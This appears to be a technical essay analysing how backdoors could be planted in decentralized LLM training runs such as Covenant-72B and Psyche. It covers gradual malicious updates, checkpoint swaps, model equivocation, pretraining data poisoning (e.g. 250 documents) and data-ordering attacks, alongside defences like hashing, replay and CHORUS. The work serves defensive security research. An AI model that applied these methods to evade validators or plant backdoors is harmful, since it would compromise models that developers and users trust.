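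The researchers wanted the model to answer dangerous requests when a prompt contained a trigger word and to refuse them otherwise. They prepared the change in advance on their own copy of the model, altering only the attacker's quarter. Then, while the four machines trained the model on conversations about finance, the attacker added a tenth of the prepared change every 25 steps.

The finished model gave harmful answers to 94% of dangerous requests that contained the trigger, as judged by a separate safety classifier. The same finance training without an attack also weakened refusals, and the resulting model answered about 20% of dangerous requests. The attack barely affected the loss on finance text, so a participant who watched only the loss would have seen nothing unusual.

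Ersoy and colleagues then gave the model further safety training on acceptable answers from the dataset that had supplied the attacker's harmful ones. The backdoor still worked on more than 60% of the prompts. When they instead added the whole change at once, at the start of the finance training, safety training erased the backdoor. This suggests size limits, which force an attacker to add the backdoor gradually, might make it harder to remove. But the one-off change was also added earlier, which may explain part of the difference.

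The result doesn't transfer directly to Covenant-72B. In the run that produced it, only one machine held each quarter of the model, so no other copies diluted the attacker's changes. If that run had averaged 20 copies of the attacker's quarter, each instalment of those changes would have shrunk to a twentieth.

In *Ghost in the Cloud*, Tang, Tang and colleagues (2026) studied runs in which a server checks the updates participants send. One check discards updates that perform badly on ordinary tasks, and the other asks each uploaded model dangerous questions and looks for harmful answers. Both stopped simple attacks. The researchers then limited how far the harmful training could move the model and mixed in safe answers to hide the trigger. With these changes, a single hostile participant reached an attack success rate of 80% across experiments on three safety-trained models, and the checks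 detected it only 7% of the time.

Both teams modelled a hostile participant, so their attackers faced limits that a coordinator could partly escape. For example, Ersoy and colleagues' attacker had to know exactly which layers it would hold, but a coordinator that assigns the layers already knows this. The server-side checks that Tang and colleagues evaded would be even less of an obstacle to a hostile coordinator, because it would run them itself.

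| Limit on a hostile participant | Coordinator whose server averages | Coordinator whose participants average |
|---|---|---|
| Has to get into the average | Adds the change directly | Selects its own participants |
| Has to pass the server's checks | Runs the checks | Runs the checks, but outsiders can repeat them |
| Size limit on each update | Can ignore it | Every participant applies it |
| Division by the number of updates | Does not affect the added change | Still applies, but more controlled participants offset it |

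The size limit and the division hold only as long as participants run software that enforces them.

### Sending different models to different participants

The discussion so far has assumed that every participant receives the same model. A coordinator that equivocated, sending different versions to different participants, would gain some influence over honest updates, because an update depends on the model that training starts from.

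Pasquini and colleagues used this influence to defeat secure aggregation. In their first attack, the server sends the target participant the real model and everyone else a version whose parameters make local training produce only zeros. The encrypted sum then equals the target's update, so the server can read it despite the encryption. Their second attack leaves fewer traces. In an image classifier, it depended on two parameters, less than a thousandth of a percent of the total, and revealed whether a particular image was in the target's training data. It was about 99% accurate when participants trained on up to 128 images at once.

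These attacks steal information rather than plant backdoors. A coordinator would gain little from them in Covenant-72B, where everyone could read the updates anyway. But where a server sends out the model, equivocation could help conceal a backdoor. The server could send a clean version to participants who seem likely to test it and the backdoored version to everyone else.

Participants can expose this by comparing hashes of the models they received, as Pasquini and colleagues propose. In federated learning, these messages normally pass through the server, which could alter them, so participants have to sign them and know each other's public keys in advance. The comparison adds a round of communication. *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning*, a 2025 survey, also recommends checking that everyone has the same model.

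A second defence builds the comparison into the encryption. In secure aggregation, pairs of participants add matching random numbers with opposite signs to their updates, so the numbers cancel in the sum. If each pair derives its numbers partly from a hash of the model, they cancel only when both participants hold the same version. Otherwise the server receives noise. *Flamingo* (2023) states that this works in its secure aggregation protocol without any overhead.

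Each round, Covenant-72B's coordinator sent out a list of updates rather than a new model. If it had sent different lists to two groups, their models would have diverged from that round on. Participants could have caught this by publishing hashes of the list and of each downloaded update. That would probably work better than hashing the whole model, since different machines can round the same calculation slightly differently, and a hash changes completely if a single digit does. Bittensor participants already post their storage keys to the blockchain, so they could publish the hashes there too.

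Comparison reveals a difference only if two honest participants hold different versions and both take part. It does not detect a coordinator that sends everyone the same bad model or gets everyone to apply the same bad update.

### The cost of refusing an update

Gauntlet's check for drifting models, the synchronization score, can make it costly for a participant to leave a suspect update out of the average. In the 2025 design, each participant submits two values from every block of its parameters, and the validator compares them with its own copy:

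$$\text{SyncScore} = \frac{1}{\alpha N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\left|\theta_j^{\text{validator}} - \theta_j^{\text{participant}}\right|$$

Here $N$ is the number of values the participant submits, and $\alpha$ is the fixed step by which every parameter moves in a round. The score is the average distance between the two copies, measured in steps. If the step is 0.001 and four sampled values differ by 0.002, 0, 0.004 and 0.002, the average difference is 0.002 and the score is 2. A score above 3 counts as a failed check.

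A participant that left out one update would probably go unpunished. If the update flips the direction of 10% of the parameters, each of these ends up two steps away from the validator's copy, so the participant's score is 0.2. But a slow attack involves dozens of updates. If the participant kept refusing them and the flips always went the same way, its score would reach 3 after 15 rounds. It would take longer if the flips went in both directions, because they would partly cancel.

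After that the penalties build up quickly. The validator runs this check in every round on every participant whose updates currently count. Each failure takes a quarter off the participant's score. With the squaring in the pay formula, five failed rounds would reduce a participant's weight in that formula to about 6% of the original, if the lowest score is zero. At Covenant-72B's pace, five rounds take less than two hours.

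Lidin and colleagues had good reasons for this rule, since participants whose models differ can't usefully average their updates, and the score gives everyone an incentive to meet the same deadlines and follow the same list. But the score measures agreement with the validator, so a participant who correctly rejects a malicious update gets the same penalty as one whose software is broken. Rejecting the update also protects only that participant's copy of the model, because everyone else still applies it.

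Participants could refuse together. They would then agree with each other, but the validator would give them all lower scores, and they would have to persuade Bittensor's other validators or continue the run without Bittensor's rewards. Organizing this during a three-hour attack seems difficult with only about two dozen participants at a time, some of whom the coordinator might control. It would be easier if they had agreed beforehand on what evidence would justify a refusal.

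### Testing updates without the coordinator

To refuse an update for good reason, participants need a test of their own. *BaFFLe* (Andreina, Marson and colleagues, 2020), an early proposal, has participants check each updated model on their private data for suspicious changes in its accuracy on particular classes of image. In experiments on two image datasets, it detected all of the backdoor attacks and raised false alarms less than 5% of the time.

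BaFFLe is a poor fit for a run like Covenant-72B. A language model has no short list of classes to compare. The method also benefits from variety in the participants' data, but Covenant-72B's organizer supplied everyone's text. Participants would also have to publish their verdicts to each other, because a coordinator that counted the verdicts could ignore them.

In *Backdoor Mitigation in Decentralized LLM Fine-Tuning*, Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues (2026) present CHORUS, a newer method that needs no coordinator. They tested it on networks of 16 participants, each of which exchanged results with three neighbours. Every participant started with the same language model, with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and trained an adapter, a small set of extra parameters that modifies the model's behaviour. One attacker trained its adapter to refuse any request that contained a trigger word.

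Without a defence, the backdoor spread to participants that had never trained on a poisoned example. By the end of the runs, the attack success rate among the attacker's direct neighbours averaged between 48% and 63%. In one setting, even the worst-affected honest participant seemed normal for the first 12 of 24 rounds, and then the attack success rate on its model climbed sharply. Participants that had tested only their own models during those first 12 rounds would have had little warning.

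CHORUS tests each adapter that a participant receives in two ways:

- The first test shows the model an example in which a request containing some random word gets a refusal, and then makes a new request containing the same word. A backdoored adapter copies the refusal much more readily than a clean one, even though the word is not the attacker's trigger. Everyone who received the adapter runs the test on 30 prompts, and they reject the adapter if a majority see refusals on more than 25% of them.
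- The second test looks for a memorized refusal. The participant collects phrases that the adapter keeps producing and measures how much more likely each phrase becomes when the prompt contains it as an example. A clean adapter's probability rises a lot, while a backdoored adapter already favours its refusal phrase and hardly moves. The participant divides the sender's rise by the rise in its own adapter and rejects the sender if the ratio is below 0.1.

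In one case, an example raised the score of the attacker's phrase by 1.07 in the honest receivers' adapters and lowered it by 0.08 in the attacker's, giving a ratio of −0.07, well below the limit. Each test alone missed some of the attacker's adapters (8% to 10% in the main setting), but together they caught all of them. The success rate among the attacker's neighbours fell to 2.2% or less, and CHORUS rejected at most 4.7% of honest adapters.

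The method also worked against an attacker that trained specifically to evade the first test. By round 15, the first test alone would have readmitted the attacker, but the second test still caught it. This was a single run, though, and all of the experiments tested backdoors that cause refusals. A backdoor that inserts a security hole into code might produce neither a refusal nor a recurring phrase.

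Using CHORUS would greatly slow a run like Covenant-72B. It made rounds three to four times as long even with much smaller models and only three neighbours to test. Participants could divide the work and publish their results, but the coordinator might control some of the participants. Biswas and colleagues assume that most of each participant's neighbours are honest, which is false if two of the three are Sybils. Only the first test relies on voting, though. In the second, participants share the suspicious phrases and each decides for itself.

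The second test has a more basic weakness. It uses the participant's own adapter as a clean reference, but that adapter isn't clean if the shared model already contains the backdoor. An example of the attacker's phrase would then hardly move the participant's adapter either. Biswas and colleagues start from ordinary pretrained models and don't test this case, but their rules suggest three possible outcomes. If the phrase is the longest one under test and the participant's figure is zero or below, the rules skip the second test for that round. A fully backdoored adapter could easily produce such a figure, as the attacker's −0.08 shows. If a longer phrase is available, the rules may discard the attacker's phrase as one that any model has already learned. If the participant's figure is slightly above zero, the ratio divides one tiny number by another and gives little information.

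The first test might still work, because it uses a fixed threshold rather than the participant's own adapter. But its signal weakened as the attacker's average refusal rate fell from 93% in round 3 to 47% in round 24, probably because the adapter had memorized its backdoor so thoroughly that examples affected it less. If everyone's model were infected and the test still worked, it would flag honest participants as well as the attacker, so it would indicate a backdoor without showing where it came from.

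Covenant-72B's participants would face this problem sooner than those in the CHORUS experiments, because they all applied the same average and held the same model after each round. The backdoor would therefore affect every copy equally. A participant could save an older copy as a reference, which would take up about 144 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. That would help only if the participant saved it before the attack began, and a newcomer would have to get a copy from someone else.

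## Replacing checkpoints and controlling the closed stages of training

A participant who loads an altered checkpoint adopts all of its parameters at once, whereas an altered update is diluted when it is averaged with the others. How much a coordinator gains by altering a checkpoint depends on how many participants load it and whether anyone still has an unaltered copy.

### How newcomers get the model

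In the 2025 version of Gauntlet, newcomers and restarting machines download the model from the location that the lead validator names. Lidin and colleagues' design allows for infrequent checkpoints. A newcomer can start from one that is many rounds old and catch up by applying the stored result of each later round.

If the coordinator has added a change $\delta$ to the checkpoint, a newcomer doesn't remove it by applying the stored results to catch up. Each result moves every copy of the model by the same amount, so the newcomer ends up with the real current model plus $\delta$.

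Giving a newcomer an altered checkpoint does little to anyone else's copy, because an update is the difference between a participant's model before and after training, so the alteration $\delta$ cancels out. Suppose a parameter is 0.800 in the real model and 0.850 in the altered copy. If training lowers the newcomer's value to 0.840, the newcomer sends an update of 0.010, much like one from a participant who started with the real model. Starting from a different model may change the direction of training somewhat, but the update doesn't carry the backdoor.

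If the validator has an unaltered copy of the model, its check for drifting models may detect that the newcomer's differs. But with two values sampled per block, the check would compare only about 1,440 of Covenant-72B's 72 billion parameters. A change to one parameter in a thousand would affect only one or two of those compared. A larger change would fail the check and the newcomer would lose its score, so a hostile coordinator could use a bad checkpoint to drive out a participant it didn't want.

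A coordinator could give the altered copy to every newcomer and wait for the older participants to leave. Covenant-72B trained for about 80 days, and many of its participants came and went in that time. If the validator penalized neither group, the altered copies could gradually replace all the originals. But if a newcomer and a long-standing participant compared their models before then, they would discover the difference.

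In Psyche, newcomers can load the Hugging Face checkpoint whose address the contract records. Whoever controls the Hugging Face account can change the files at that address unless it names a particular version. If newcomers instead collect the model layer by layer from different participants, a dishonest participant supplies only part of it. Ersoy and colleagues' attack through a quarter of a model's layers suggests that controlling part of a model may still be enough to compromise it. A newcomer could request the same layer twice and compare the copies, but would have to tolerate small differences because, according to Nous Research, even honest copies in Psyche differ slightly.

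Prime Intellect has automated this kind of comparison. *Prime Collective Communications Library* (Keiblinger, Sieg and colleagues, 2025) describes software in which each participant sends a hash of its model to a master server. The server identifies any copy that differs and tells its owner to download a replacement from another participant. This repairs honest errors well, but a hostile master could report a good copy as faulty and send its owner to a Sybil participant. The owner would have some warning, because in a correctly working run participants download at this step only after joining. The hash catches accidental differences, but it is non-cryptographic, so an attacker could probably construct a different model with the same hash.

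### When everyone reloads at once

One bad copy stands out when two dozen participants have good ones. But after a full restart, everyone may load the model from the same place, in which case all of $\delta$ enters the official model. Participants can't detect the change by comparing their new copies, because they all match. They would need a copy saved before the restart.

A restart also gives the coordinator an excuse for sudden changes in the parameters and the loss. Going back to an earlier round changes nearly every parameter, and participants will expect the loss to jump if the data or learning rate changes at the same time. The coordinator can cause a restart by letting a destructive update through and then offering to repair the damage.

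Psyche pauses at the end of every epoch, and when too few participants remain or too few witnesses confirm the results. An ordinary pause is less risky than a restart because participants who stay should still have the model, so only newcomers need to download it. If all the honest participants leave during the pause, it is effectively a restart.

Participants could protect themselves with little effort by publishing a cryptographic hash of the model every few rounds. After a restart, each would hash the model it received and compare the result with the last published hash, and with older ones if the coordinator claimed to have returned to an earlier round. A mismatch would show only that the model had changed since the last published hash, so if a run published hashes once a week, a false checkpoint could pass as up to a week of new progress.

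### Replaying the stored updates

Replay closes that gap. If someone keeps a trusted starting model and every update that counted, anyone can apply the updates again and compare the result with the official checkpoint. Repeating the averaging formula for $T$ rounds gives

$$\theta_T = \theta_0 - \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \frac{\alpha_t}{n_t}\sum_{i \in S_t} u_{i,t}$$

Here $u_{i,t}$ is participant $i$'s update in round $t$ after the run's usual rescaling. Replay needs no training, and because it takes each upload as given, it is unaffected by the leftovers that stop outsiders from reproducing an upload exactly.

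For Covenant-72B, the record would have to include the starting model, the list of selected participants for each round, their updates, the rescaling code and the step size, which changed during the run. The updates take up most of the space. Each contains one value in 64, and Lidin and colleagues used 14 bits per value: 12 for its position and 2 for the value itself. This gives the following approximate sizes:

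| Record | Size |
|---|---|
| Starting model at four bytes per parameter | 288 gigabytes |
| One update | 2 gigabytes |
| One round, with 16.9 updates | 33 gigabytes |
| One day | 2.3 terabytes |
| The whole run, about 5,500 rounds | 180 terabytes |

A determined group could afford this, and it could store much less by restarting from each checkpoint it had verified. But participants can delete old files from their buckets, so the group would have to copy the updates during the run.

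Storing only each round's average would save space. In the 2025 design, each parameter moved up or down by a fixed step, so one bit per parameter was nearly enough, or about 150 megabytes a round for the 1.2-billion-parameter model. Such a record can show that a checkpoint follows from the averages, but not that the averages follow from what participants sent.

Rounding complicates the comparison. Computers round after each addition, so adding 17 updates in a different order can change the last digits. Under the 2025 rules, a tiny difference could flip the sign of an average close to zero and move a parameter a full step the wrong way. The replay therefore has to use the same order and precision as the run.

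With those fixed, an exact match seems achievable. Keiblinger and colleagues report that most optimizers (the rules that turn updates into parameter changes) give bit-for-bit identical results if every participant receives the same updates, even on graphics chips. Nous Research warns that two identical chips may get different results from the same training work. Both can be true, because applying an agreed update takes much simpler arithmetic than training.

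The number format matters more than the order. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (Miahi and Belilovsky, 2026) studied models whose trainer stores each parameter in four bytes but rounds it to a two-byte format, BF16, for calculations. In reinforcement learning, about 99% of the rounded values stayed the same from one step to the next. A change shows up in BF16 only if it exceeds roughly 1/256 of the parameter's value.

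For example, a parameter of 0.0256 has to move by about 0.0001 before its rounded value changes. If each step moves it by 0.000003, that takes around 33 steps in the same direction. The four-byte copy adds up these small movements, but a replay that rounded after every step would discard each one, so the parameter would never change. Pretraining takes larger steps, so a replay of Covenant-72B would lose less to rounding, but it should still keep the four-byte values throughout.

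If the only starting model available is in BF16, each parameter may be off by up to about 0.4%, and that error will remain in the final model the replay produces. The error doesn't grow, because the stored updates don't depend on it. But whoever compares the models has to accept differences of that size, and a dishonest coordinator could hide small changes among them. It is uncertain whether changes that small could carry a backdoor.

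Even an exact match proves only that the official model is the starting model plus the recorded updates. The match would still be exact if a Sybil participant had submitted a malicious update or if the selection had been biased. Replay does force the coordinator to make its changes through the updates, where size limits apply and others can inspect them.

### Covenant-72B's offline fine-tuning

All of this stops at the last open round. Covenant AI then trained the model offline on another 14.8 billion tokens of conversations and instructions to produce Covenant-72B-Chat. This supervised fine-tuning ran for 36,500 steps on conversations of up to 4,096 tokens, then 20,500 steps on longer ones. Ordinary web text made up 20% of the second dataset. Lidin and colleagues describe the other data as open conversation collections and material on chat, code, mathematics, science and agentic tasks (in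 which a model acts through tools).

The stage added only about 1.3% to the tokens the model had seen, but it shaped how the model answers people. An organizer could add a backdoor much more easily here than during the open run. It would control the whole training process, so it wouldn't need to favour certain updates or register Sybil participants, and no honest updates would dilute the backdoor. It could include examples of the hidden behaviour in the training data or edit the parameters directly. The backdoor would also be more likely to last, because no later training followed this stage, while one planted during the open run might fade during fine-tuning.

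The participants had protection against a false copy of the base model because those present in the last round had the same model and could compare it with the one Covenant AI released. No outsider had a copy of the chat model to compare with the release. Subtracting the base model from the chat model gives the exact change in parameters, but ordinary fine-tuning also changes them, so the difference alone doesn't show which changes, if any, came from tampering.

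None of this suggests that Covenant AI did anything wrong. Fine-tuning is small enough to run on one organization's machines, which was probably simpler. But based on token count alone, the open run could have done the fine-tuning in about 74 rounds, or 26 hours, although the longer conversations would have slowed it down.

Psyche shows that post-training can take place in a decentralized run. Nous Research's *The Next Phase of Psyche* announced that the network would take on supervised fine-tuning, with smart contracts coordinating the runs in the open and no human intermediary. The company's *Introducing Hermes 4.3* presents its first production model post-trained entirely on Psyche. Hermes 4.3 started from Seed-OSS-36B, a model by the Chinese company ByteDance, so Psyche's participants could observe the post-training but had to take the base model on trust.

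### The central trainers of INTELLECT-2 and grail-v0

In some reinforcement learning runs, the closed part is the trainer that changes the parameters at every step. INTELLECT-2 works this way, and so does the system described in *grail-v0*, a Templar Research post by Erfan Miahi. In grail-v0, participants on Bittensor use the current model to solve maths problems and upload their attempts. Validators check samples of the attempts, and a central trainer uses the attempts to update the model, publishing a new version about every six minutes.

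The checks in both systems test the participants. In grail-v0, a validator recalculates parts of the model's internal state at 16 positions to check whether the participant used the version of the model that the trainer published. If that version contained a backdoor, participants who used it would still pass. Anyone who went back to an older, clean version would probably fail and be banned for about two hours.

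Templar Research calls the whole training loop "public and verifiable", pointing to open code, live training logs and visible attempts. But the trainer produces the logs, so a hostile organizer could report figures from an honest copy of the model while publishing a different one. The trainer also has a lot of choice over which attempts to use, because participants produce three to four times more than it needs. It drops groups in which every attempt earned the same reward and ranks the rest by a published method, but outsiders would have to repeat the ranking to confirm that the trainer followed that method.

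To check the trainer properly, an outsider would have to repeat its calculations. This looks possible in principle for grail-v0, because the reported run trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for about 320 steps, and the attempts and model versions passed through shared storage. But the outsider would also need the trainer's settings and the exact attempts it used, in order. Many optimizers keep running averages of past steps, which a published model doesn't contain. Prime Intellect's documentation lists this optimizer state as a separate part of the checkpoints its trainer saves. An outsider who started the check at the first step wouldn't need saved averages, since there are no past steps at that point.

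INTELLECT-2 would be much harder to check. Each round of training drew on 4,096 attempts and made eight changes to a 32-billion-parameter model. Jaghouar and colleagues kept only the last five versions of the model on the relay servers during the run. Someone with only the published model, problems and code can examine the result and read how the trainer was supposed to work, but can't confirm that the trainer's changes came from the approved attempts.

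Outsiders who saved every version of the model could at least look for changes too large for honest training. Miahi and Belilovsky calculate that one step of the optimizer Adam, with common settings, can move a parameter by at most about ten times the learning rate, or 0.00003 at the rate they used. They also found that more than 98% of the rounded parameter values stayed the same over eight steps. A trainer that pasted in a large, widespread change would break this pattern, but one that taught the backdoor gradually through ordinary training steps would not.

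Saving the versions doesn't have to take much space. Miahi and Belilovsky's method sends only the values that changed, which reduces each new version of a 7-billion-parameter model from 14 gigabytes to about 140 megabytes. The receiver can still rebuild the trainer's published version exactly.

### What releasing more would let others test

Covenant AI released intermediate checkpoints from the open run as well as the base and chat models. These help most in tracing a suspicious behaviour that someone has already found, and much less in finding a trigger that nobody suspects. If the chat model shows the behaviour and the base model doesn't, fine-tuning is the likely source. If the base model already shows it, earlier checkpoints can narrow down when it appeared.

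Other releases would support different tests:

| Material released | What outsiders could test | What they still couldn't tell |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoints from within a closed stage | When a known behaviour appeared | What caused it |
| Training data for the stage | Whether it contains suspicious examples | Whether the organizer used exactly this data |
| Training code and settings | Whether the stated method is sound | Whether the organizer ran this code |
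| All of these, plus data order and optimizer state | Whether repeating part of the stage gives a similar model | Whether small differences come from rounding or tampering |

The data would be most useful if the organizer published a hash of it before fine-tuning began. Otherwise, the organizer could remove the poisoned examples before releasing the data.

People who don't trust the closed stage can also fine-tune the base model themselves. At Covenant-72B's pretraining speed, a participant with eight B200 chips would need about 17 days to process 14.8 billion tokens, and a smaller dataset might be enough. Their version would avoid anything the organizer added during fine-tuning, but a backdoor already in the base model might survive their fine-tuning.

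## Swapping, poisoning or reordering the training data

Whoever controls the training text can influence the open part of a run without altering a checkpoint or registering Sybil participants. Honest participants train on the text they receive, so if it is poisoned with a backdoor, they train the backdoor into the model even though their software is working correctly.

### From public dataset to participant

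In Covenant-72B, the text went through four steps before anyone trained on it. The coordinator could have interfered at each of them:

1. Choosing the sources. About 1.09 trillion tokens came from DCLM, a public collection of web text. For the last 14.2 billion, Lidin and colleagues put together their own mixture: 27% instructions, 20% synthetic web text, 15% code, 13% mathematics and 25% ordinary web text, which kept the model from forgetting what it had learned. An organizer could slip its own documents into either part.
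2. Tokenizing. The organizer converted all the text into token numbers in advance. A shard is then a list of numbers that nobody reads, although anyone can turn it back into text with the tokenizer, which is public.
3. Hosting. The organizer kept the shards in online storage. A thief who swapped a shard there could later restore the original.
4. Assigning. In the 2025 design, a seed, the participant's identity and the round number together determine which data a participant gets. Whoever picks the seed affects who trains on what, and when.

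Participants downloaded shards ahead of time and replaced the used ones in the background. This saved time, but it also removed the evidence of what they trained on. Keeping the shards would take little storage. At four bytes per token, one participant's text takes up 47 megabytes per round, or about 260 gigabytes over all 5,500 or so rounds.

Comparing copies is less useful for training data than for checkpoints, because participants are supposed to receive different text. Two participants can compare only the parts of their assignments that overlap.

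Nous Research says participants in Psyche can avoid relying on a data server by keeping their own copy of the text. But the 20 trillion tokens planned for Consilience would take up about 80 terabytes at four bytes each, so many participants would probably prefer the server. Covenant-72B's training text would fit into 4.4 terabytes.

### Why checks on participants miss poisoned text

A participant that trains on a poisoned shard still computes its update correctly. The update has a normal size and lowers the loss on ordinary text. Psyche's planned verification has two participants train on the same data and compares their results, but the results would agree if both participants received the same poisoned text. Anyone who repeated the calculation from the same shard would also get the same result.

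A participant might notice poisoned data in its own loss. Suppose gibberish in one 2,048-token sequence raises that sequence's loss from 2.5 to 7.5. In a batch of 192 sequences, the average rises by only 0.026, which could easily pass for ordinary variation. A participant that recorded each sequence's loss separately would see the jump, but harmless junk, which is common in web text, can cause similar jumps. Poison written in normal prose wouldn't stand out this way.

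Gauntlet also gives participants a reason to train on whatever they receive. Lidin and colleagues wanted to stop people from copying someone else's update or submitting the same one under several identities. The validator therefore applies the loss test twice, once on text assigned to the participant and once on random text, and keeps a running record:

$$\mu_i \leftarrow \gamma\,\mu_i + (1-\gamma)\cdot\text{sign}\left(\text{score}_i^{\text{assigned}} - \text{score}_i^{\text{random}}\right)$$

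The sign is +1 if the update helps more on the assigned text and −1 if it helps more on the random text. The number $\gamma$ sets how slowly the record $\mu_i$ changes. A participant that ignores the assigned data altogether gets a mixture of +1 and −1, so its record drifts towards zero. The validator multiplies each participant's rating by $\mu_i$, so a participant with a record near zero loses its pay and its place in the average.

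Skipping poisoned text can be worse for a participant than ignoring the assignment. If $\gamma$ is 0.9 and a participant with a perfect record of 1 fails every test, its record falls to 0.80, then 0.62, and drops below zero at the seventh failure. With five tests per round and 24 participants, seven failures take about 34 rounds, or 12 hours.

The outcome depends heavily on how much text the participant skips, however. Suppose its update lowers the loss by 0.003 on assigned text it has trained on, by 0.002 on random text, and not at all on the poisoned text it skipped. If a fraction $f$ of the validator's sample is poisoned, the score on assigned data is $0.003(1-f)$, which falls below the random-text score of 0.002 only when $f$ exceeds one third. A participant could therefore safely drop a few suspicious sequences, but it would be penalized for refusing a shard that was mostly poison.

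A hostile validator could avoid this limit by testing participants only on the poisoned sequences. Everyone who had skipped them would fail, which would also show the coordinator who was filtering the data. Even an honest validator could penalize participants for leaving out an intruder's text, if the intruder had replaced shards in storage and the validator read its test samples from the same place.

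Gauntlet lets participants train on extra data. A participant that found poisoned text could train on it as required and add examples in which the trigger leads to normal behaviour. But this would correct only one of 17 updates, so publishing the suspicious text would probably help more.

### How many documents a backdoor needs

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando et al., 2025) found that the number of poisoned documents mattered more than their percentage of the training data. For years, researchers had described poisoning in percentages. If an attacker had to control 0.1% of the data, for example, a larger dataset would require more poisoned documents.

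They trained language models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, on about 20 tokens per parameter. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each dataset at random positions. They trained each combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then several hundred random tokens. The backdoor made the model write gibberish after the trigger. The researchers compared the perplexity of the model's output, a measure of how unpredictable the text is, with and without the trigger. They counted an increase of more than 50 as a successful attack.

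The attack failed with 100 documents, but with 250 the increase exceeded 200 at every model size. For the 13-billion-parameter model, 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of its training data. They made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training data, a share more than 20 times as large, but the effect was similar.

The same pattern held for a second backdoor, which made a 6.9-billion-parameter model switch from English to German. It also held when the researchers fine-tuned a finished 8-billion-parameter model to obey harmful requests after a trigger, even as they increased the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000.

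Gibberish is an easy behaviour to teach, and the researchers chose it because they could measure it during pretraining. They didn't test whether these backdoors survived the later training that turns a base model into an assistant. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the German backdoor. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) likewise says that the result makes poisoning more plausible but doesn't prove that 250 documents could teach a frontier model a complex way of stealing data.

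### The same number in Covenant-72B

Covenant-72B was trained on 1.1 trillion tokens, or about 537 million sequences of 2,048 tokens. The poisoned documents used by Souly and colleagues averaged 1,680 tokens, so each would fit into one sequence. If 250 sequences were poisoned, they would make up about one in two million. Spread evenly over the 70 participants who contributed at some point, they would number fewer than four each. Across the whole run, one would appear about every 22 rounds, or roughly every eight hours.

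Because the run discarded about 31% of updates, a coordinator that placed poisoned documents at random would need about 360 to leave 250 in the updates that counted. It could instead give them to participants whose updates nearly always count.

Applying the result to Covenant-72B is extrapolation, because that model has more than five times as many parameters as the largest one Souly and colleagues trained, and was trained on about four times as many tokens. Its training method also differed, though averaging is probably not the main obstacle to applying the result. A sequence makes up 1/192 of a batch, and averaging 17 updates reduces its weight to 1/3,264, about what it would have in a conventional run that processed all 3,264 sequences together.

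Compression could matter more. The leftovers that participants stored for later uploads shrank by 5% every round. If the backdoor's small changes stayed in those leftovers, they would lose half their effect after about 14 rounds. Souly and colleagues didn't test this kind of training.

The end of the run looks like a better place to insert poisoned documents. The final mixture lasted only about 71 rounds, or 25 hours, so little later pretraining could remove a backdoor. Outsiders also have no single public original to compare the mixture with. But 250 poisoned documents would make up about one in 28,000 of its sequences, and the offline fine-tuning that followed might still weaken the backdoor.

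### Backdoors that survive later training

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (October 2026), Hu, Hu and colleagues addressed the questions about complex behaviour and later training. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text, 0.1% of it poisoned. They then used only clean data to turn the models into agents that type commands on a computer, training them on example conversations, human preferences and finally with reinforcement learning. The backdoor made the agent download and run an attacker's script.

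One trigger was a rare string of characters. The other was a file path containing a particular company's name, which might turn up in ordinary work on that company's machines. The researchers gave each agent 32 attempts at every prompt and counted a success if at least one attempt ran the attacker's command.

| Model size | Success with the file path | Success with the rare string |
|---|---|---|
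| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

Larger models were more vulnerable to poisoning, and ordinary benchmarks did not reveal it. After pretraining, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on these benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for the clean model.

The wording of the poison had a large effect. Some documents showed a conversation in which the agent obeyed the trigger, while others stated the rule in normal prose, for example in a note about a software change. With the file path and the largest model, the prose documents reached 92.7% and the conversations only 3.2%. A participant that searched its shard for strange conversations would miss the more effective version. Hu and colleagues also cite work by Bouaziz and colleagues showing that the trigger doesn't have to appear explicitly in the training text.

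This attack planted a more useful backdoor than the gibberish one, but it used far more poisoned documents. When Hu and colleagues cut the number to 2,500, still ten times what sufficed for gibberish, the success rate with the rare string fell to 1.4%. That result comes from a single training run, and they didn't try the file path with that few documents.

In Covenant-72B, 0.1% of the training sequences would be about 537,000, or nearly six per participant in every round. A participant who read 1,000 of its own sequences at random would have a 63% chance of seeing at least one poisoned sequence, though it would still have to recognize it. If the whole run contained only 250, the chance would be about 0.05%. A coordinator that wants a complex backdoor probably has to accept the greater risk of detection, unless larger models need much less poisoned data.

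### Clean data in a chosen order

A coordinator may not need to add any text. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2021), in *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks*, showed that the order of clean data can also mislead training. Each batch changes the model, so the next batch acts on a slightly different model. For two batches A and B and a learning rate $\eta$, the result of training on A and then B is approximately

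$$\theta_2 \approx \theta_0 - \eta\,(g_A + g_B) + \eta^2 H_B\, g_A$$

Here $g_A$ and $g_B$ are the gradients, which give the direction and strength with which each batch pulls the original model. $H_B$ describes how B's gradient changes as the model's weights change. The middle term is the same in either order, but the last term becomes $\eta^2 H_A\, g_B$ if the model trains on B first.

Suppose a single parameter starts at 0 and the learning rate is 0.1. Batch A has the gradient $\theta - 1$, and batch B has the gradient $3(\theta + 1)$. Training on A first moves the parameter to 0.10 and then to −0.23. Training on B first moves it to −0.30 and then to −0.17. The order alone changes the result by 0.06. With a learning rate of 0.01, it would change the result by only 0.0006.

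Shumailov and colleagues trained two image classifiers, ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 (roughly 11 and 25 million parameters), and a small model that sorts news articles by topic. Changing only the order of whole batches reduced ResNet-18's accuracy from about 91% to 78%–80% but barely changed the news model's accuracy. Moving individual examples between batches did more damage. The image models' accuracy fell to chance level in almost all later passes through the data, and the news model's accuracy fell from 91% to as low as 57%.

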